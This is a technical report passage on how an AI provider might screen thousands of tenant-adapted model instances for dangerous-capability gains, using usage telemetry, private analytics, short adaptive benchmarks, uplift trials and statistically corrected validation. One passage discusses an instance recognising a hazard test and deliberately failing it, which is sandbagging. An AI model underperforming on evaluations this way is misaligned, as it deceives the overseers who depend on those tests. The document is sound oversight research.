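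They also used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Across groups of conversations, the classifiers' flag rates correlated at 0.71 with a separate model's ratings of how concerning the conversations were. The classifiers wrongly flagged some harmless programming questions related to security, as well as the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A high flag rate for the security firm's instance might therefore reflect only its line of business.

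Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that the system's labels sometimes put conversations in the worst light, for example by describing ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". It also notes that two runs on the same data produce different groups of conversations. It recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories instead when measuring how common something is.

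Most of this research leaves out the customers most likely to have adapted instances. The pilot excluded Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers and its API customers, who connect their own software to the model. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers ChatGPT messages up to September 2026, also excludes enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI's earlier study, summarised in its *How people are using ChatGPT*, drew on 1.5 million consumer conversations. It reported only on groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A provider would have to test for itself how well these methods work on business tenants.

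### Privacy with a mathematical guarantee

Clio relies on models to leave out private details, and the models can fail to do so. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations and found that an attacker who already knew a few facts about a user could learn the user's illness in up to 65 percent of cases. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Outside auditors could not identify any users in the pilot's data, though Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not rule out their attack.

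Differential privacy provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. It limits how much one record can affect the published result. Let D and D′ be two sets of conversations that differ by a single conversation. For any set of possible results E,

Pr(result from D is in E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result from D′ is in E) + δ

With ε = 1, one conversation can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more random noise.

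In *Urania* (2025), Liu, Cohen and colleagues built a version of Clio with this guarantee. A model labels each group using only a list of common keywords, which the system chooses after adding noise to their counts. At the weakest privacy setting they tested, the system captured 72 percent of the topics that an ordinary version found, but at the strongest it captured only 8 percent. They could not tell which kinds of topic disappeared, but rare hazardous ones could well be among them. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes Google's later use of the method on real requests for generated images.

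*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids embeddings. A model proposes topics from the noisy keyword counts, then sorts the conversations into them. More noise leaves fewer specific keywords, so the topics become broader, but they still make sense. Google has also worked on protecting the data during the analysis. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system in which a model answers questions about conversations inside sealed hardware, and outsiders can check that the hardware runs only approved computations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the technical design.

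For a fleet, a lot depends on what the guarantee protects. If it covers everything a tenant does, it prevents screening by design. Replacing a harmless tenant's records with a hazardous tenant's could then hardly change the chance of a flag:

sensitivity ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, the screen could catch at most about 8 percent of hazardous instances. If the privacy guarantee covers only single conversations, the provider can still count each tenant's tasks by topic. The noise needed for ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.4 tasks, which is small compared with the biotechnology company's 160 virus-engineering tasks this month. Liu, Cohen and colleagues protect single conversations, while Cohen and colleagues allow either choice.

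### Does an instance gain most where it works most?

Telemetry may show where an instance's capability is growing, because an instance that trains on its own work or keeps notes about it gets its new information from the tasks its tenant provides. The biotechnology company's instance can learn about viruses from each of its 160 tasks, but not about breaking into networks. Its gains should therefore be largest in the subjects it works on most.

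The argument doesn't apply to an instance that a tenant fine-tuned once and then left unchanged, because such an instance learns nothing from use. It is strongest for a model like Cursor's Composer, whose live sessions become training data. It is weaker for instances with memory, because in the experiments on stored notes, more experience often added little or made agents worse.

Usage records also reflect what users want as well as what the model can do. On Claude.ai, coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent. In its *Economic Index* report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) attributes part of this shift to student holidays and an influx of casual users.

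The time a model works unaided can also grow without a gain in capability. The Decoder reports that the longest stretches of unaided work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was steady, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release, so users may also have become more willing to leave the agent alone. A slow model can also take a long time over an easy task. Anthropic, quoted by Latent Space, distinguishes how long a model runs from how difficult its task is. The evaluator METR measures difficulty by how long the task would take a person, and a provider should record an estimate of that time.

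Success rates seem closer to capability, but they depend on who is using the model. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The study used a model to classify whether each session had succeeded and to identify hard evidence of success, such as passed tests, and signs of failure, including errors and repeated attempts. Sessions by apparent novices reached verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for sessions by users who appeared to be at intermediate level or above.

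Suppose the success rates are 15 percent for novices and 30 percent for everyone else. If novices fall from 80 to 20 percent of a tenant's users, the tenant's success rate rises from 18 to 27 percent without any change in the model. This could easily happen as staff gain experience. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than newer users, after accounting for differences such as the task and the choice of model. A learning instance and its users may therefore improve over the same months, and the success rate combines both effects. The provider could subtract the improvement at similar tenants whose instances don't learn. If success rises by 9 points at the first tenant and 5 points at the others, the remaining 4 points are a better estimate of what the instance gained.

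Success can also fall while capability rises, because users bring harder tasks to a better model. Anthropic found in its January 2026 *Economic Index* report that Claude's success rate falls as the time a person would need for the task increases. The biotechnology company's success rate fell from 72 to 69 percent, but the breakdown shows improvement on both kinds of task:

| | Success at the last full test | Success this month | Share of tasks, then and now |
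|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter tasks | 80% | 90% | 80%, then 30% |
| Day-long tasks | 40% | 60% | 20%, then 70% |
| All tasks | 72% | 69% | |

The provider should therefore compare success on tasks of similar difficulty. Even that may not be enough for laboratory work, because while a coding session can end with a passed test, an experiment may fail weeks after the conversation in which the model helped plan it.

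Early findings from METR's part of the Anthropic pilot come closest to linking telemetry with capability. METR compared Claude's estimates of how long coding tasks would take people with how long the tasks took with different Claude models. According to Anthropic, newer models appear to save significantly more time. This suggests telemetry can detect differences in general ability between model generations. Differences between two instances of the same base model will usually be smaller, and METR's study did not cover hazardous capability.

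Telemetry also can't show a gain that nobody uses. The biotechnology company's instance might have learned enough from routine protocols to help with a dangerous experiment. No employee has ever asked it to, so the first sign of this ability in the records could be a harmful request.

### Measuring a change in topics

A provider can summarise how far a tenant's work has changed with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q is a topic's share of tasks at the last full test and p is its share this month, the divergence is

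D = Σ p × ln(p/q)

where Σ adds up the results for all topics. D is zero if no share has changed. For the biotechnology company:

| Topic | Share at last full test (q) | Share this month (p) | p × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Data analysis | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Documents | 19.5% | 18% | −0.014 |
| Virus engineering | 0.5% | 2% | 0.028 |
| Total | | | 0.013 |

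When students go on holiday, the shift on Claude.ai from coursework to personal use gives a divergence of 0.021, assuming work accounts for the other 46 percent in both periods. This is larger than the divergence when a laboratory quadruples the share of its use that goes to virus engineering. The divergence treats all topics alike, so the provider should also set a threshold for each hazardous topic.

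Random variation can produce a divergence too. With k topics and samples of n and m tasks, the average divergence when nothing has really changed is about

(k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m)

For 20 topics and 500 tasks in each sample, that is 0.038, nearly three times the biotechnology company's figure. Using fewer topics or more tasks reduces the noise. Clio's groups change between runs, so the provider must also keep the topics the same from month to month. If a topic had no tasks at the last test, q is zero and the divergence is infinite. The provider can avoid this by adding a small number, such as half a task, to every topic's count.

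The divergence also does not measure the amount of work. An instance that does ten times as many tasks in the same proportions has a divergence of zero, although it has had ten times as many chances to learn. The biotechnology company's virus-engineering tasks rose sixteenfold, from 10 a month to 160, while their share only quadrupled. A provider should also count the tasks in each hazardous topic since the last full test.

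### A vaccine laboratory and a chemistry-software company

Suppose 150 of the 10,000 tenants work with viruses, and one of them is a vaccine laboratory. If the provider flags every instance that often discusses virology, all 150 will need full tests, which will use half the annual budget. The topic is somewhat informative. If 10 of the fleet's 20 hazardous instances belong to these tenants, about 7 percent of the group is hazardous, compared with 0.1 percent of the other instances. But the provider can't tell the vaccine laboratory from the other 149 tenants by topic.

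The provider could give the laboratory's instance one full test and repeat it only when something relevant changes. If the instance has fixed weights and no memory, another year of virology is no reason to retest. If it learns from its work, it could improve for years while the divergence stayed at zero, so the provider should also watch the number of virology tasks since the last test and the success rate on tasks of similar difficulty.

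The other tenant writes software that helps paint and plastics manufacturers plan chemical reactions. Its instance trains on this work, which the provider's system files under programming. The instance's topic shares don't change, and no safety classifier flags it. Yet Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training on harmless chemistry can raise a model's scores on hazardous chemistry, while training on more distant sciences raises them much less. The software company's instance could become more capable at hazardous chemistry in the same way.

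Labelling each task by the knowledge it requires as well as its purpose would help. Anthropic's system gives each conversation only one description, although Anthropic estimates that about 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. With a second label, most of the software company's tasks would count as chemistry. But so would most tasks from many harmless tenants, and the provider would need another signal, such as a short chemistry benchmark, to choose between the tenants.

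### Tenants without records

Some tenants' contracts forbid the provider to keep their conversations. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to Zero Data Retention*, the company doesn't retain eligible API customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Its existing safety systems for these customers assess each interaction separately, so they could miss a pattern that builds up over months. OpenAI is previewing a system that looks for patterns across related interactions without giving its staff access to the content. Clio's safety runs also leave out certain trusted organisations with similar agreements.

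An on-premises instance, which runs on the tenant's own computers, may send the provider no records. The provider may not even know that the tenant has continued to train the instance.

Treating missing records as a sign of low risk would probably bias the screen, because tenants with sensitive work have more reason to keep it private. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 instances have no records, and these include 10 of the 20 hazardous ones. If the screen catches 9 of the other 10 and none of the unrecorded ones, its measured sensitivity will be about 90 percent in a validation sample drawn only from instances with records. Across the whole fleet, it catches 9 of 20, or 45 percent. Giving the unrecorded instances the average risk of the recorded ones would still understate their risk, because that average is 0.125 percent and the true rate among the unrecorded instances is 0.5 percent.

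The provider should treat these instances as a separate group with unknown risk and reserve some full tests for them. But if it tested 100 of the 2,000 at random, it would probably find none of the hazardous ones, so it also needs signals that don't depend on stored conversations. If it hosts an instance, it still has the weights and can run a short benchmark. It could also ask the tenant to let it store a topic label for each task and delete the text.

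A provider can require record-keeping as a condition of access to its riskiest features. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which gives approved users more permissive cybersecurity models, doesn't include zero data retention by default. For an on-premises instance, the provider could require the tenant to run a short benchmark after each round of training and report the score, but it would have to trust the tenant to test the latest version.

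## How well do short benchmarks stand in for full dangerous-capability tests?

A short benchmark can mislead a provider in two ways. With so few questions, its score may be a poor estimate of the full benchmark score, and even an exact full score may be weak evidence of whether someone could do harm with the instance's help. Researchers have studied the sampling problem thoroughly on ordinary benchmarks. The evidence on the link to harm comes from a few trials with human volunteers, and their results are mixed.

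### Item response theory

A question that every instance answers correctly can't help a provider tell them apart. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates how much each question reveals about the ability of whoever answers it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use a common version, in which a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

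p = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones, and c is the success rate of a very weak model, which may be guessing. Abilities in their study run from about −3 to 3. The information in a question depends on how steeply p rises with ability:

information = (slope of p)²/(p(1 − p))

Take a virology question with four options, where a = 1.5, b = 1 and c = 0.25.

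| Ability of the model | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 29% | 0.01 |
| 0 | 39% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.24 |

The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With thirty questions like this one, the standard error would be about 0.3 for a model at ability 1 and 1.6 for a model at −1, because the weaker model would mostly be guessing.

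The method can also separate models with equal scores. Two models in the study each answered 83.3 percent of a commonsense test correctly, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6 because one had solved more of the hard questions.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, cut the general-knowledge test MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100. They fitted an item response model to the answers of AI models already run on the full test, grouped questions that needed similar abilities, and picked one question from each group. To estimate a new model's score on the full test, they combined its results on the 100 questions with predictions for the others. The average error was about 2 percentage points, even for models newer than those used for fitting.

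They also tried 40 models that developers had fine-tuned for fields such as code, biology and finance, which resemble a provider's adapted instances. The errors rose only slightly, but they were predicting an average over 57 subjects, so a large gain in virology would barely change it. They also expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions while answering complicated ones, and a narrowly trained instance could well do this.

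Metabench (Kipnis et al., 2025) also uses item response theory. It divides the range of abilities into bands and picks the most informative question for each band, according to *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026).

Both methods give every model the same questions, whereas an adaptive test chooses each question based on the model's answers so far. Li, Tang and colleagues' version, ATLAS, starts with a question of medium difficulty and updates its ability estimate after every answer. It picks each next question at random from the five that are most informative at the estimated ability. It stops when the standard error is small enough, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500. The table gives the average error in the predicted full score, in percentage points, with the number of questions in brackets.

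| Method | WinoGrande (commonsense) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | HellaSwag (everyday events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 4.9 (100) | 2.1 (100) | 2.4 (100) |
| tinyBenchmarks | 5.0 (100) | 2.5 (97) | 1.9 (97) |
| Metabench, main set | 5.4 (133) | 1.7 (154) | 5.0 (93) |
| ATLAS, strictest setting | 4.8 (70) | 2.3 (48) | 2.0 (41) |

ATLAS needed roughly half as many questions as random sampling to reach similar accuracy. That saving is useful, but much smaller than the reduction of up to 90 percent that Li, Tang and colleagues report relative to the full benchmarks.

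They estimated the properties of their questions from more than 3,000 models. Bowyer and colleagues, who need far fewer models, pick questions that predict the total score but overlap little with each other, then use regression to predict the total. When they had full results from 30 models and used 5 percent of each benchmark's questions, their predictions had smaller errors than those of earlier methods. A provider could easily run a complete multiple-choice benchmark on 30 instances to get the same kind of data.

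A provider may not need to shorten multiple-choice tests, though. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered set has 868 biological-threat questions. If each takes 200 tokens to read, running all of them on 10,000 instances would take about 1.7 billion tokens, or roughly $3,500 at $2 per million. Shortening would save far more on agent tasks, where a single attempt at a cyber task costs around $10. But item response methods need questions with known properties, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that these may not exist for safety-critical tasks. It proposes instead to stop a test once the results are precise enough, which doesn't require knowing the difficulty of the questions in advance.

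### Models better than those used for fitting

A screen is meant to find instances that have become unusually capable, and predictions from a few questions are least accurate for these. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models on each. In one experiment, they fitted the methods to a random three-quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the other, they fitted the methods to the weakest half and predicted the scores of the top 30 percent. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

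| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Prediction with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression did best on similar models and then became almost three times as inaccurate as a plain average. More questions hardly helped it.

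For example, suppose the instances used for fitting have true scores that average 50 with a standard deviation of 7, and a 50-question sample adds an error of about 7 points. The best prediction for an instance of this kind is then halfway between its sample score and 50. With a danger line of 70, the provider will miss a new instance that truly scores 80, because its predicted score will be about 65.

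Pulling all predicted scores uniformly towards the average leaves their ranking unchanged, so it would do less damage if the provider tested the 300 highest-scoring models. But a regression also gives some questions more weight than others, and the questions that best separate weak models may not best separate strong ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured errors in predicted scores, so their results don't show how much less accurate the ranking would be.

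AIPW predicts the new model's answer to every question from other models' answers. It then corrects the total using the prediction errors on the questions the new model did answer. This is the same idea as Cochran's regression estimator for double sampling. AIPW did slightly better than the plain average on stronger models, though the advantage nearly disappeared at 200 questions.

*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* describes a method that customises the evaluation for each model, because fixed subsets work only if new models tend to get the same questions right as old ones. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) predicts benchmark scores from other models' past answers, even if those models answered different questions. A provider may well have such records, but it would still be predicting an unusual model's score from ordinary models' answers, so the plain average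 is probably the safer default for a hazard screen.

### Noise and pairing

If an instance has a 50 percent chance of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05

or 5 points. The questions may carry less information than this suggests. If they come in 20 groups of five, and an instance always gets a whole group right or wrong, the test is worth only 20 questions and the standard error is 11 points.

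To measure a gain, the provider also needs the base model's score, which has its own error. If the base model and the instance take separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. It is much smaller if both take the same questions, since a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. For a single question,

variance of the difference = variance for the instance + variance for the base − 2 × covariance

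Suppose the base model scores 50 percent and the instance 56, with 46 of the 100 questions answered correctly by both. The variances are 0.246 and 0.250, and the covariance is 0.46 − 0.56 × 0.50 = 0.18. The standard error is then

√((0.246 + 0.250 − 0.36)/100) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 points. The provider would need about 3.6 times as many questions to reach this precision with separate sets.

Even paired tests can produce many false alarms in a large fleet. Suppose no instance has gained capability, but each gives a different result from the base model on 14 questions in 100, with changes equally likely in either direction. About 400 of the 10,000 instances would appear to have gained 7 points or more, which is more than the provider could check with its 300 full tests. Using 400 questions instead of 100 halves the standard error, but retesting only the flagged instances on new questions takes fewer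 questions overall. The same noise makes a signal's correlation with the full test look weaker than it is, but a provider can correct for this when estimating the correlation.

### Scoring expert solutions instead of answers

An instance may improve at a hard task for some time before it solves one. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for this progress by having a model read an expert's solution instead of writing its own. At each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers compare these probabilities with the token the expert actually wrote, for example by checking whether it was among the model's five most likely choices. They then take a weighted average:

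metric = Σ(weight × match)/Σ(weight)

Suppose the expert's token is among the top five at the first and third of three positions, and the weights are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The metric is (0.2 + 0.4)/1.5 = 0.4. The weights can be larger at positions where the model is uncertain or the expert's token is rare. Combining ten measures of agreement or uncertainty with eight weightings gives 80 metrics, and a single reading of the solution yields all of them.

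Patel and colleagues used these metrics to rank 18 models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights, on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. They fitted the ranking on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every possible split. The average rank correlation with actual performance was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single metric and 0.36 for the models' loss on ordinary web text.

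The 18 models differed greatly in size and training, so they were easier to rank than instances of one base model would be. A smaller test, on successive versions of a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, comes closer to a provider's problem. In that test, the best metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with accuracy. But a model usually improves on many measures at once as it trains, so this is still weaker evidence than a test on separate instances with different gains would be. Patel and colleagues also did not test agent tasks.

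An advantage of the method for hazard screening is that the model can't refuse, because it doesn't write an answer. Safety training might still lower the probabilities it gives to dangerous text. The provider would need detailed expert solutions to dangerous tasks and would have to guard them closely. It would also have to rule out a change of style as the cause of a higher score. For example, the biotechnology company's instance has processed millions of words of laboratory protocols, so it would predict the wording of another protocol better even if it had learned nothing useful from them.

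### From exam questions to laboratory work

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards. It suits a first-phase signal because a program can mark the answers immediately. But recognising the right answer among four is easier than producing it. Jin and colleagues used item response theory to score hazardous knowledge in the twelve commercial models they tested. They regard four-option results as an upper limit on what a model could recall in an open-ended answer.

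Open-ended answers are hard to mark. When Jin and colleagues compared an automated judge with three experts, the judge ranked harmful answers by usefulness in roughly the same order as the experts (a correlation of 0.63) but scored them 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. A provider could use such a judge to rank its instances, but not to decide whether one has crossed a fixed danger threshold.

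Agent tasks take many steps, so small improvements can compound. If an intrusion takes ten steps and a model completes each one 90 percent of the time, it succeeds 35 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds 60 percent of the time. The same improvement would raise its score on a 100-question exam about the individual steps by only 5 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

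Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a technical background alternated between working with language models and working with only the internet. Another 47, who could program, were each assigned to just one of these conditions. Access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 4, raising accuracy from roughly 5 percent to over 17 percent.

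The models' own scores predicted the novices' results unevenly. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 percent, while novices using models scored 25 percent. On a test about human pathogens, both scored 41 percent on average. Model access raised the novices' score on one coding task from 17 to 78 percent. It made no clear difference on a long virology task, which Zhang, Knight and colleagues suspect was because they had given everyone the key research paper.

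Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used models from the same generation, chosen for their high scores on biology benchmarks and with safety classifiers switched off. The 153 novices had to work out their own methods for five tasks and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results. Access to the models made no significant difference to completing the core sequence, but the details are less reassuring:

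- In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, and they did so about six days earlier.
- More people in the group with models reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group to finish the core sequence, and only 6.6 percent did. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

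Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why high benchmark scores didn't carry over to lab work. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

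Neither trial can be used to estimate how much extra danger a 10-point benchmark gain represents, because both compared people with and without models, rather than people using weaker and stronger ones. A trial comparing two instances directly would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5 to 10 percent. It would be more practical to run trials on a few instances with very different benchmark scores, and to record progress through the steps as well as final success.

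### Do hazard scores only track general ability?

A model that is generally good at biology will usually do well on questions about dangerous biology. In Jin and colleagues' study, hazardous knowledge rose within all four model families over 41 months of releases. Li, Tang and colleagues found that college and high-school chemistry tests ranked models in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.90 between the ability estimates. They didn't test hazards, but their result suggests that an ordinary chemistry benchmark would predict much of the difference between models on hazardous chemistry.

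That doesn't help much within a fleet, because its instances share a base model and differ far less in general ability. Suppose the score on a hazard benchmark and the full-test score each consist of general ability plus a part specific to that test, and the two specific parts are unrelated. Let the specific parts have a standard deviation of 3 points. Across a varied collection of models, where general ability has a standard deviation of 10, the correlation between the tests is

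10²/(10² + 3²) ≈ 0.92

In a fleet where general ability has a standard deviation of only 2, it is

2²/(2² + 3²) ≈ 0.31

The same benchmark would look excellent in a published comparison of models and be a poor screen for adapted instances.

A useful hazard benchmark therefore has to detect specific knowledge, which can vary separately from general ability. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models knew much less about biological threats than the unfiltered one but did about as well on unrelated tests. Training on a narrow collection of dangerous material could presumably raise hazardous knowledge without raising general ability, and a general benchmark would miss the change. A provider could run both a hazard test and a harmless test in the same science, then look for instances whose hazard score has risen more than the harmless score predicts. It should still follow up instances where both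 scores have risen, since broad skill in chemistry can be dangerous too.

### Saturation, refusals and recognised tests

If the base model already answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, no adapted model can gain more than 5 points. The provider could keep only the questions the base model gets wrong, but this can create a false gain. Suppose the base model has a 50 percent chance on every question, and the provider keeps those it failed on one attempt and counts its score on them as zero. An unchanged copy would then answer about half of them correctly and appear to have gained 50 points. The provider can avoid this by using one set of attempts to choose the questions and a fresh set to measure the base model's score.

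Refusals can hide ability in both short benchmarks and full tests. When Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran models alone on their long virology task, they scored refusals as zero. Filters outside the model can also hide ability. In Jin and colleagues' study, the service's filters silently blocked up to 78.6 percent of replies for some models. A provider can run its benchmark without those filters and record refusals separately from wrong answers. For multiple-choice questions, it can also compare the probabilities that the instance assigns to the four options, which doesn't require the instance to agree to answer.

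An instance may also have seen the questions before. A few participants in Zhang, Knight and colleagues' study found questions from two of the public benchmarks online, and an instance with web access could do the same. A tenant could also train on the answers by accident. Adaptive tests reduce this risk by varying the questions between models. Two models taking ATLAS shared only 11 to 23 percent of their questions on average.

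Adaptive tests are more vulnerable than fixed ones to an instance that recognises a hazard test and fails deliberately. After a few wrong answers, the test would switch to easier questions, and the instance might never face the ones that reveal dangerous skill. The provider could check for this by giving every instance some hard questions regardless of its earlier answers, and presenting some of them as routine work. If an instance solves 60 percent of problems presented as ordinary laboratory work but only 40 percent of equally hard ones in exam format, the provider should treat 60 percent as the better estimate of its ability.

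## How is the link between a cheap signal and the full test estimated?

A provider uses a validation sample to measure how well a signal works, and how it picks the sample can affect the result as much as the signal's quality does. If the provider fully tests only flagged instances, for example, it will never see a hazardous instance that the signal missed.

### A validation study in five steps

1. Fix the definitions. Before testing, the provider writes down which full-test result counts as hazardous and which signal value triggers a flag. A threshold picked after seeing the results will fit the accidents of this sample and probably do worse on the next one.
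2. Draw the sample. The provider picks instances at random from both the flagged and the unflagged group, and records what share of each group it picked.
3. Run the two measurements blind. Evaluators who know that the signal flagged an instance may work harder to draw out its best performance, which would make the signal look more accurate than it is.
4. Weight the results. If the provider tests one unflagged instance in 30, each hazardous one it finds there stands for 30.
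5. Report the sensitivity with an interval, because a handful of hazardous instances can't determine it precisely.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, followed most of these steps on a related problem. They built AI scanners to check records of agents at work for flaws in the benchmark, such as an answer left where the agent can find it. They finalized the scanners and the threshold, then aimed to have people grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each benchmark. They weighted each graded record by the number of records it represented.

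The intervals were wide. One scanner for broken tools had a sensitivity of 74 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 42 to 100. Mohl and colleagues calculated that a usable estimate needs about 100 confirmed positives, which would mean grading about 1,000 randomly chosen records if a tenth of them have the flaw. If 0.2 percent of instances are hazardous, a fleet would need 50,000 instances to include 100 hazardous ones.

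The graders could see the scanners' output, so the study wasn't blind. Seeing it may have helped them notice real flaws, but it may also have moved their grades closer to the scanners' and made the scanners look better.

### Verification bias

Doctors usually reserve an invasive test, such as a biopsy, for patients whose first test was abnormal. The patients with confirmed results are then a biased sample, and this verification bias makes the first test look better at catching disease than it is. A provider that runs its full tests mainly on flagged instances has the same problem.

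Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. If the provider flags N₁ instances and leaves N₂ unflagged, and h₁ and h₂ are the hazardous shares among the instances it tested in each group, then

corrected sensitivity = N₁h₁/(N₁h₁ + N₂h₂)

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an example with 500 patients.

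| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among those biopsied | Estimated diseased in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan appears to catch 50 of 55 cases, or 91 percent. The corrected estimate is 67 of 117, or 57 percent.

The correction assumes that, among instances with the same signal, the choice of which to test does not depend on how dangerous they are. This assumption fails if staff test an unflagged instance because they heard something worrying about the tenant. Such instances are more likely to be hazardous than other unflagged ones, so the correction would overestimate the number of misses. If tenants with something to hide can refuse the full test, the correction would underestimate it. Where several signals decide which instances to test, the provider has to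 apply the correction separately to each combination of results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this extension for three screening tests.

Even when the assumption holds, the result can depend on one or two patients. Five of the 40 patients with normal scans were diseased. If only one had been, the corrected sensitivity would be 87 percent, and if none had been, it would be 100 percent. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening programmes of 5,000 people in which a tenth got the definitive test. The true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95 percent of the corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. They concluded that the standard corrections are inadequate when there are few known misses, as there are with a good screen.

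### When 300 tests find no misses

Suppose the provider tests all 517 instances that the earlier screen flagged out of 10,000, and finds that 18 are hazardous. It also tests a random 300 of the 9,483 unflagged instances and finds no hazardous ones. These 817 tests cost about $16 million, nearly three times the annual budget.

All 18 known hazardous instances had flags, so the naive sensitivity is 100 percent. The Begg–Greenes correction gives the same answer, because h₂ is zero. But the provider has looked at only 3 percent of the unflagged group. If a share p of that group is hazardous, the chance of finding none in n tests is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

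p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 300 clean tests the provider can be 95 percent confident only that at most 1 percent of the unflagged instances are hazardous. One percent of 9,483 is about 95 instances, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 18/(18 + 95), or 16 percent.

If the screen missed two instances, its true sensitivity is 90 percent. The 300 tests have only a 6 percent chance of including either miss. If they did include one, it would count as about 32 missed instances, and the estimated sensitivity would fall to 36 percent. The estimate would therefore almost certainly be either 100 percent or 36 percent, not the true 90 percent.

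More tests help slowly. To rule out k or more misses with 95 percent confidence, the provider has to find nothing in a random share f of the unflagged group, where

(1 − f)ᵏ = 0.05

| Number of misses ruled out | Share of unflagged instances to test | Full tests | Sensitivity is then at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 14% | 1,320 | 49% |
| 10 or more | 26% | 2,460 | 67% |
| 3 or more | 63% | 5,990 | 90% |

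Ruling out three or more misses would cost about $120 million. If there are two misses, a sample that large has an 86 percent chance of including at least one, and the provider could then no longer rule out three or more.

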